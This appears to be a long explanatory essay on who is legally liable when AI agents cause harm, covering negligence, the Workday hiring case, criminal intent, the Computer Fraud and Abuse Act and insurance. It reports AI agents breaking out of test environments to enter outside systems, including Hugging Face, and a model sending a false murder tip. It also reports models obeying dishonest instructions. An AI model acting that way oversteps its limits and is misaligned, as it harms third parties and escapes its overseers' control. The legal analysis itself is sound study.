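But non-delegable duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) trace their defining features to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a girl who suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Such duties may also exist in prisons and care homes, where people depend on an organisation that has already taken charge of them. The visitor with the broken wrist had no such relationship with the lift company, and the woman who lost her house had none with the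 property-management firm.

Even a patient may face the same problem, that nobody committed a wrong. Under *Woodland*, the organisation is liable for the negligence of whoever did the work, and in the NHS example the defect could be the developer's fault. The position is less clear if a carefully built tool misses a tumour that a competent doctor would have seen. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks the party owing the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But that does not settle whether somebody else must have been negligent, and English courts have yet to decide.

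### Judging the output like a person's work

A court could instead treat the AI agent's acts as the company's own. Courts already do this with contracts made through machines, as with the car park's ticket machine. This approach works well where liability doesn't depend on carelessness, as in defamation. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce would treat a business as the publisher of an AI system's statement if it "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The woman who lost her house could therefore argue that the firm authorised its agent's reports to the credit bureau.

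This would not be enough for the visitor, who has to show both that the act was the company's and that it was careless. A driver who hits somebody because the brakes failed without warning, for example, has not been negligent. The visitor therefore also needs a standard for judging what the agent did.

In 2018, the law professor Ryan Abbott proposed that when a computer has taken over a person's job, courts should compare what it did with what a reasonable person in that job would have done. The visitor would win by showing that a reasonable clerk would have marked the report as urgent, and would not need to explain how the model works. Courts already apply negligence law without much regard to what the defendant was capable of. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver although she could not yet drive that well. Courts could apply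 a similar test to software without pretending that it has a mind.

Under this test, an organization can be liable for an AI system's mistake even when the system's overall record is good. A program that reads X-rays better than most radiologists might still miss a fracture that any medical student would see, and the hospital would have to pay. That seems right, because an excellent record does not excuse an employee's careless mistake either. The test is less useful for work that no person has ever done, such as comparing ten million transactions overnight. It also leaves a victim without compensation when a reasonable person would have made the same mistake.

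### Paying for every injury

A legislature could require compensation even when no one did anything wrong, as American states did for accidents at work. Before the 1910s, an injured worker usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent, and often could not. Workers' compensation laws required payment for any injury arising out of the job, whoever was at fault. In return, workers gave up the right to sue their employers for negligence. The payments covered medical bills and part of their lost wages, but not pain and suffering.

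Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose a similar exchange for highly automated vehicles, which can drive without a person ready to take over. Manufacturers would pay for all bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they could no longer bring an ordinary lawsuit against the manufacturer. The scheme would begin once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles.

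Holding the manufacturer liable closes the gap for someone injured by a driverless car, because the victim only has to link the injury to the car's operation. It also gives manufacturers a reason to prevent accidents that no court would blame on carelessness. It makes sense to hold manufacturers liable rather than passengers, because manufacturers design the system that drives the car and passengers have little influence over it.

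This approach suits cars because a broken leg is always a loss, and it is usually clear that the crash caused it. Office agents often harm somebody even when they work properly. A correct report to a credit bureau hurts the debtor's credit, and screening software turns down most applicants because there are too few jobs. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, cites testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through one company's recruiting software in 2024, while employers made more than 27 million job offers. More than nine in ten applications therefore led to no offer. A compensation scheme would need a standard for separating wrongful rejections from the rest.

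Political agreement would also be harder to reach. Abraham and Rabin recall that workers' compensation passed after labour and management found a common interest. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, they argue that carmakers, consumers and the public would have to do the same. Workers had unions and dealt with their employers every day, but someone like the woman who lost her house has no ongoing dealings with the firm that harmed her and no organisation to bargain for her.

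### The software vendor as the employer's agent

The recruiting software in that testimony belongs to Workday, the defendant in the leading American case on who is responsible for automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and, by his account, was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

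American discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. A legal agent is someone who acts for another person and under that person's control, so the agent here is Workday the company, not its software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent of employers. If his account is true, employers handed Workday part of their traditional job of choosing whom to reject, and Workday can itself be liable.

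Lin gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor can be liable as their agent, nobody seems to be liable. Lin also saw no basis in the statutes for treating employers who delegate hiring to software differently from those who delegate it to people.

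The ruling avoids the missing-wrong problem for reasons particular to discrimination law. Lin rejected the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that or was careless. The visitor with the broken wrist has no comparable statute.

Control is an awkward part of the theory. A legal agent must be subject to the employer's control, yet Lin mentioned customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason for making Workday liable. Chang replies that employers keep the right to control Workday because they can reconfigure features, overrule results or end the contract. But customers can do these things with most business software, so the ability to do them hardly shows which vendors are agents.

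Chang's more useful test is how much of the decision the vendor has taken over. A company that sells a searchable database of candidates only supplies a tool, while one whose software rejects people before a recruiter sees them is an agent. A vendor whose software only makes recommendations is also an agent if recruiters almost never overrule them. The test resembles regulations that California adopted in October 2025, which define an employer's agent to include someone who performs the employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

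No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this decision. More than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July 2026 that Workday could not take the age claim to an early appeal. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group. She will hear both disputes on 9 March 2027.

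According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software is harmless, because most applications fail anyway and people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the software disadvantaged them, because calling Workday an agent only makes it a possible defendant.

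### Which firm is the enterprise

An employee usually has one employer, but an AI agent often has a developer and a separate deployer. English courts have faced a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver, who negligently injured a man. The board had to pay because the hirer could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. By that reasoning, the developer should pay for harm caused by how the property-management firm's agent matched names, because the firm decided only which debts to pursue.

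But the firm also gave the agent access to the credit bureau and could have required a person to confirm each match. The 2005 decision in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* fits these facts better. A worker on loan crawled through a duct and flooded a factory, and the Court of Appeal made two companies share the liability equally because both could have stopped him.

Sharing the loss is harder when neither organisation did anything wrong. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, and Mills & Reeve, note that an NHS trust that has compensated a patient could seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act. But the Act allows such a claim only against someone who is also liable to the patient. If the developer took reasonable care and owes the patient nothing, the trust bears the whole loss unless its contract provides otherwise.

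It matters which firm ends up paying. Suppose 1,000 lift companies use the same agent, which misses two urgent reports a year at each of them. The developer could halve the misses for £5 million a year, preventing £40 million in injury costs. If the developer were liable, it would make the improvement. If only the lift companies are liable, none of them will spend £5 million to save itself £40,000. Each might pay £5,000 more for a safer agent, which would cover the developer's cost, but only if it could tell that the agent was safer. However, only the lift companies can check the agent's work every day or keep it away from reports it handles badly.

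Chang would rely on contracts to divide the cost, and notes that Workday already negotiates over such risks with its customers. A large employer can realistically do this, but a landlord who accepts a subscription's standard terms cannot. Victims would be better served by a rule that made the developer and the deployer each liable for the full amount and let them settle their shares afterwards. The rule would need an exception for open-weight models that a deployer downloads and runs itself. Chang would exempt the developer in such cases, because the deployer has no contract with the developer and has delegated nothing to it.

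## Crimes that require intent

A court can make a company compensate a victim even if nobody there meant any harm, but it can rarely convict anyone of a serious crime in that case. Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the offence specifies. For example, a traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel is not guilty of theft if they believed it was their own.

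When an AI agent carries out the act, there may be nobody who had the intent the crime requires. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the agent cannot have that intent in law, because the law treats AI as software or property and does not recognise it as having a mind. The people behind the agent may have wanted only a lawful result. In that case nobody is guilty of the crime, even though there is a victim and perhaps a complete log of what happened.

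### When a person means the crime to happen

A user who tells an AI agent to break into a competitor's server is as guilty as one who breaks in personally. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that AI essentially doesn't change the legal analysis of such a user.

Criminal law also has a doctrine for people who get somebody else to do the act. Someone who sends a small child to steal a wallet, or gives an unsuspecting courier a parcel of drugs, is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. The child and the courier are innocent agents because they lack the mental element of the crime. An AI agent fits this doctrine easily if a person meant the crime to happen.

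Krook describes how the doctrine could fail. An AI agent with a payment card can hire people through gig-work platforms who may not know what they are taking part in. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out a rival's prices, and the agent pays a courier to collect a laptop from the rival's reception desk, telling the courier that the owner has agreed. The courier is innocent, so a court would normally look to whoever deceived the courier. But that was the agent, and the user had asked for something lawful.

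Krook would close this gap by making both users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. That seems harsh on the courier, who knew the least about the plan.

When a chatbot encourages a crime, there may also be no accomplice to hold accountable. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." A court later sentenced Chail, who plainly had the required intent himself. Krook argues that a human who had encouraged him this way would probably have been guilty too, because English law requires only a few words of encouragement.

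A developer whose model helps a criminal is rarely an accomplice, because American law requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of helping the crime succeed. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Staff at the website Backpage rewrote prostitution advertisements to disguise them, and several of its executives were convicted or pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged FedEx, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. But FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The developer of a general-purpose model is much more like FedEx than like Backpage.

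### What followed the intrusions of 2026

During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers entered outside companies' systems without permission. No human is known to have asked them to, so the intrusions raise the question of whether criminal law can deal with an act that nobody intended.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI said on 21 July that the intruder was its own AI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) adds that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that its models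 had entered three organisations' systems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. Those two learned of a possible crime against them only because Anthropic reviewed its tests. Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions of their own.

State officials responded first. In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop the tests until it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

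On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the first known lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion. It sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit also relies on California's ban on blaming the AI, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The ban removes a defence, but the nonprofit must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The computer crime claim therefore depends heavily on the nonprofit's allegation, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

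California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided this difficulty when he sued OpenAI on 16 November under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

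Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which may matter more to the company.

Federal prosecutors showed less interest. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reported that the FBI had announced no investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone in AI who broke the criminal law, but his promise did not establish whether anyone had.

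By 9 October, Anthropic had reported the visa applications that its model had submitted, and another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. That day the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, repair any harm and help the affected organisations prevent a recurrence. It told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to those affected. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force called this process "not optional" but named no penalty for ignoring it. The task force also called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent". Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nobody at Anthropic is known to have had one.

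In November the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). By early December, no criminal charge against any of the companies and no payment to a victim had become public.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to violate the Act, but it does not change what prosecutors have to prove.

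| Clause | What the prosecutor must prove | Difficulty when a model enters a system during a test |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation, which obtained information | No human is known to have intended the access |
| (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation, with intent to defraud, which obtained something of value | Nobody is known to have meant to defraud anyone |
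| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting code or commands and intentionally causing damage | Nobody is known to have meant to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, which recklessly caused damage | Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, which caused damage and loss | The damage can be accidental, but the access cannot |

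Cohen and colleagues think clause (a)(5)(B) is the most promising for a prosecutor. They suggest that a company might be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and tested it with some connection to outside networks. But the clause applies to someone who deliberately enters a system and then recklessly damages it, so it does not obviously cover someone who recklessly lets a program enter one.

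Whether there was any damage could also be disputed. Under the Act, damage means impairing data or a system, or making either unavailable, so copying a file may not count. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

*United States v. Morris* (1991) is the closest precedent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had never meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required only that he intended to access the computers, not to cause damage.

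Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* in support of liability because the program did its damage without further direction from its creator. The case does show that unpredictability is no excuse for someone who sends a program into other people's computers. But Morris wrote his program to enter them, whereas OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test. *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, which Cohen and colleagues also cite, has the same limitation because Porsche deliberately sent the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car.

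Victims can sue under section (g) of the Act, usually if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, and investigating a break-in can easily cost that much. They have to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, but they still have to prove a violation, including intentional access. The section also rules out claims for negligently designed software. A company in Hugging Face's position might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, which doesn't require intent.

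### Whether running the test was reckless

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not bring charges under the Act as it stands. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not even know that the intrusion was happening.

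Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI and cybersecurity, thinks this excuse works only once. Kajunju argues that a company that allows another intrusion after several have occurred has acted at least knowingly.

Repetition is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, which in criminal law usually means being practically certain that the harm will happen. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year and one in 1,000 causes an intrusion. The developer can be almost certain that at least one test will cause an intrusion that year, but any particular test has a 99.9 per cent chance of not causing one. Similarly, a construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can predict that a worker will eventually die, but that does not mean it knowingly killed the worker.

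To be reckless, a person must consciously disregard a substantial risk without a good enough reason. AI developers have a reason to run these tests, since they need to know how well a model can hack before they release it. At a House hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require such tests. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that a company was reckless in how it contained or monitored the model. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the same hearing that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", such as who designed the test environment and who supervised the runs. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chilson wanted the law to require reasonable care in those decisions. But failing to take reasonable care is negligence, which falls short of recklessness.

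Prosecutors have found it hard to persuade juries to convict companies. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

In California, a person can be guilty of murder without intending to kill, if they know that they are endangering someone's life. The state's Supreme Court held this in 2007 in the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. She ignored repeated advice to muzzle them and knew that she was not strong enough to hold them. The dogs had been involved in about 30 incidents before they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted Knoller of murder and manslaughter, and the court's ruling followed a dispute about the murder verdict.

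OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control, compared with the 30 incidents with dogs. But it gave investigators that figure after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the figure does not show what the staff who ran the July test already knew. If they knew of many earlier incidents and changed nothing, the charge of recklessness would be strong.

Even then, a prosecutor would need an offence for which recklessness is enough. Homicide law has several, which is why Indiana could charge Ford. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has none for the access itself, so a company could be reckless and still not be guilty. English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to gain unauthorised access. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that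 can cause such harm should be a crime.

### Convicting the company

A company can commit a crime through its staff. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that an employee had given to favoured customers. A company can be guilty under this rule if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

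But some employee must have committed the crime. The visitor with the broken wrist faced the same obstacle. American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). That could help prosecutors if one engineer knew that a model tended to break out and another knew that its containment was weak. It helps less with intent, because combining the lawful intentions of two employees doesn't produce an intent to commit a crime.

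Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July intrusion, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". The acts are the same, which shows how much depends on the missing mental element. Just Security expects courts to come under growing pressure to treat agents like employees for this purpose. Courts would then have to decide whether the agent was acting within its job and for the company's benefit. In the Hugging Face case, it is hard to see how OpenAI benefited from an intrusion that undermined its own test.

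A conviction of the company might also do little to close Danaher's retribution gap.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover hacking that no human intended. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

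The more detailed account in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) suggests that operators and developers would face different standards. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

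"Should have known" is a negligence standard. A developer could be guilty under that wording without noticing the risk, although the label "reckless design" implies that it did notice. The difference may matter little for the largest developers, who measure their models' hacking ability and so cannot deny knowing about it. Their trials would be about whether their precautions were reasonable, which is also the main issue in a negligence claim. A small company that adapts somebody else's model is more likely not to know what the model can do, and imprisoning its managers for carelessness would be much harder to justify than making them pay.

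The bill would solve the problem of intentional access in a case like Hugging Face's, where OpenAI was both developer and operator. It would not help with harmful acts other than hacking, such as the false murder tip. Bailey doubts that amending the Act is the right approach, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply equally to every technology. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison said he wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. One gap is the lack of an offence of reckless access. Ohm sees a role for criminal law but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

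Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

### People who ask for a result and leave the method open

OpenAI's staff seem not to have wanted an intrusion, but other people may be happy for an agent to break the rules as long as they don't have to tell it to. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*.

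In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported it for money. Higher numbers paid more, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to write explicit rules for it, such as what to report after rolling a one, about 75 per cent were honest.

A third group set only a goal, using a dial that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. Between 12 and 16 per cent of them chose full honesty. Nobody in this group had to tell the machine to report a six after rolling a two. Participants also cheated more when they could choose the machine's training data, which again let them cheat without explicitly telling it to lie.

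The researchers then had participants write instructions in ordinary language, either to an AI model or to another person. Participants did not consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from humans, but the models were far more likely to carry out completely dishonest instructions. Telling a model specifically not to cheat reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Inferring a guilty mind from a vague goal would be harder in practice than these experiments suggest. Lying was the only way to increase the payment, so participants who understood the task knew that maximizing profit meant lying. A landlord who asks an agent to recover unpaid rent has many lawful ways in mind and may never think of an unlawful one. The stakes in the experiments were also small, and nobody risked prosecution.

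The results are still a problem for any law that depends on an explicit instruction. Such a law would catch the minority willing to write the dishonest rule but miss many of those who turn the dial, and it would give people a reason to keep their instructions vague. Rules on market manipulation that depend on a trader's intent have the same weakness.

American courts already have a partial answer in wilful blindness, which lets them treat a person as knowing a fact if that person suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. Suppose the user who wanted a rival's prices reads the agent's log, sees that it used a stolen password, and asks for next month's prices in the same words. A jury could easily conclude that the user knew what would happen. It would be harder to conclude this about a user who never opened the log, because choosing not to look is evidence of wilful blindness only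 if the user had some reason to be suspicious, and most people don't read the logs of software that seems to be working.

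## When the liable party cannot pay or cannot be found

A firm worth $4 million can pay only $4 million of a $10 million judgment, so its victims lose the other $6 million. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm that cannot pay in full also has less reason to prevent accidents. Other victims get nothing because they cannot find the defendant or cannot prove which of several parties caused the loss.

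### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose the firm with the $10 million risk is worth $4 million. Its agent still earns $120,000 a year and has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing the loss. The $60,000 check would cut that chance to 1 per cent. Even if a court orders it to pay $10 million, the firm can lose only $4 million, so it treats the accident as a $4 million loss.

| What the firm does | Yearly cost under strict liability | Yearly cost under negligence |
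|---|---|---|
| Skips the check | $80,000 in expected damages | $80,000 in expected damages |
| Buys the check | $60,000 for the check and $40,000 in expected damages | $60,000 for the check |

Under strict liability, the check saves the firm only $40,000, so the firm skips it. The firm also keeps the agent running, because $120,000 of income exceeds $80,000 of expected damages. A firm that could pay the full $10 million would switch the agent off.

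Under negligence, the firm buys the check because taking reasonable care removes its liability. The victims are also better off. Under strict liability, they face $200,000 of expected losses and can expect to recover $80,000, leaving $120,000 uncompensated. Under negligence, they recover nothing, but the check reduces their expected losses to $100,000.

Under strict liability, the check pays for itself only if it costs less than 1 per cent of the firm's assets. At $60,000, that requires assets of more than $6 million. Under negligence, skipping the check puts 2 per cent of the firm's assets at risk, so assets of more than $3 million are enough. A firm with less than $3 million skips the check under either rule.

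This advantage of negligence disappears if the victims cannot prove that skipping the check caused their loss, because the firm then pays nothing whether or not it does the check. Damages for a lost chance would restore the incentive to do it. The firm would owe half of the loss, or $5 million. That is still more than it has, so it would again risk $80,000 a year by skipping the check.

Large developers can pay for most accidents, but not for a catastrophe. A model with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm imposes an expected loss of $100 million a year. A strictly liable developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $5 million of that. It would spend at most $2.5 million a year on a safeguard that halved the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. Weil's proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents are meant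 to make developers pay for some of the difference.

### When insurance restores care

A legislature could require the firm to insure against the full $10 million. The firm is unlikely to buy that much cover voluntarily, because 60% of the premium would go toward damages it could not have paid anyway.

How compulsory insurance affects the firm's level of care depends on whether the insurer can tell if the firm has the check. The table assumes the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

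| | Insurer can observe the check | Insurer cannot observe the check |
|---|---|---|
| Premium with the check | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Premium without the check | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's cheapest way to run the agent | Buy the check, for a total of $160,000 | Skip the check, for a total of $200,000 |
| Agent that earns $120,000 | Firm switches it off | Firm switches it off |
| Agent that earns $180,000 | Firm runs it with the check | Firm switches it off |

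If the insurer can observe the check, the firm has the same incentives as a firm with plenty of money. If the insurer cannot observe it, the firm gains nothing by being careful, so the insurer assumes the firm will skip the check and sets the premium accordingly. An agent worth running with the check then becomes too expensive to run. Full cover can also make a firm less careful. Without insurance, a firm worth $8 million would buy the check because it would save the firm $80,000 in expected damages. With full cover, the firm would lose nothing in an accident, so it would have no financial reason to buy the check.

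*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that only firms with enough assets may carry on a risky activity. The rule does not weaken a firm's incentive to take care, so it may work better than insurance when insurers cannot observe what firms do. But requiring $10 million would exclude the firm with $4 million, even if its agent earned $180,000 and was worth running. Shavell also argues that neither requirement is usually needed when a firm's victims are its own customers, because they can take the risk into account when they buy, which the woman who lost her house could not do.

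Insurers can verify technical safeguards more easily than people's habits. For example, they can test whether an agent asks for approval before contacting a credit bureau, but not whether the person approving the request reads it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer, has auditors try to make agents leak data or behave dangerously, and it sets its prices by the results (Fortune, 2025). But an audit is out of date once the developer changes the model. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes a startup called Harbor that would deal with this by monitoring every agent a client runs, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk. Harbor raised $10 million, which a single loss like the one in the example would use up, so an insurer can also be unable to pay unless a larger one backs it.

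### What insurers cover in 2026

Most insurance policies did not mention AI until recently, so they covered AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC estimates more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in such policies. AIUC sells specialist cover, so it gains if companies distrust their existing policies.

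In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which normally includes defamation. The third applies to a company's products and completed work. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create content or responses. If the lift company's policy had the broadest exclusion, it would probably not cover the visitor's broken wrist.

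The insurer Berkley has an even wider exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use any of these exclusions. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A company may also have the wrong kind of policy. Policies for technology errors are for firms that supply AI tools, not firms that use them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

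Specialist insurance is available, but its limits are low. Armilla (2026) announced a policy that covers agents' wrong decisions and their failure to refer a problem to a person. It pays up to $25 million per organisation, but no more than $5 million for any one model. With this policy, the $4 million firm could pay its victims at most $9 million if one model caused the harm.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many AI systems can fail at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss, collects about $100 million a year in premiums. If the losses are independent, it pays about ten claims a year and breaks even. If every firm uses the same model and one bad update hits them all once a century, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a single year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC study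 behind the 90 per cent estimate, describes cover in the billions as achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

The study also describes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses. Anthropic conceded in its October 2026 share filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance had not even paid all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an incident.

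### Developers as a backstop

The law could make a richer party pay the damages the firm cannot. If the developer had to cover the missing $6 million, the check would reduce the firm's expected damages by $40,000 a year and the developer's by $60,000. Together they would save more than the check costs, so the developer would have reason to build it into the agent or give a discount to firms that use it.

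Shavell would extend liability in this way only to a party that has money and can influence what the injurer does. A developer that runs the model on its own servers usually meets both conditions. It can set safe defaults and cut off a customer who ignores them. A developer has no such influence if anyone can download its model, and no developer is rich enough to cover the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

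A regulator could instead require the check. This would work even for a firm with no assets, but the firm would still run its agent too much. With the check in place, the $4 million firm would expect to pay $100,000 a year under strict liability and earn $120,000, so it would run the agent even though the agent's full cost to society is $160,000.

### Pooled funds on the nuclear model

A nuclear accident can also cost more than the responsible company is worth. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. Their liability is capped, and Congress decides what to do about any damage above the cap.

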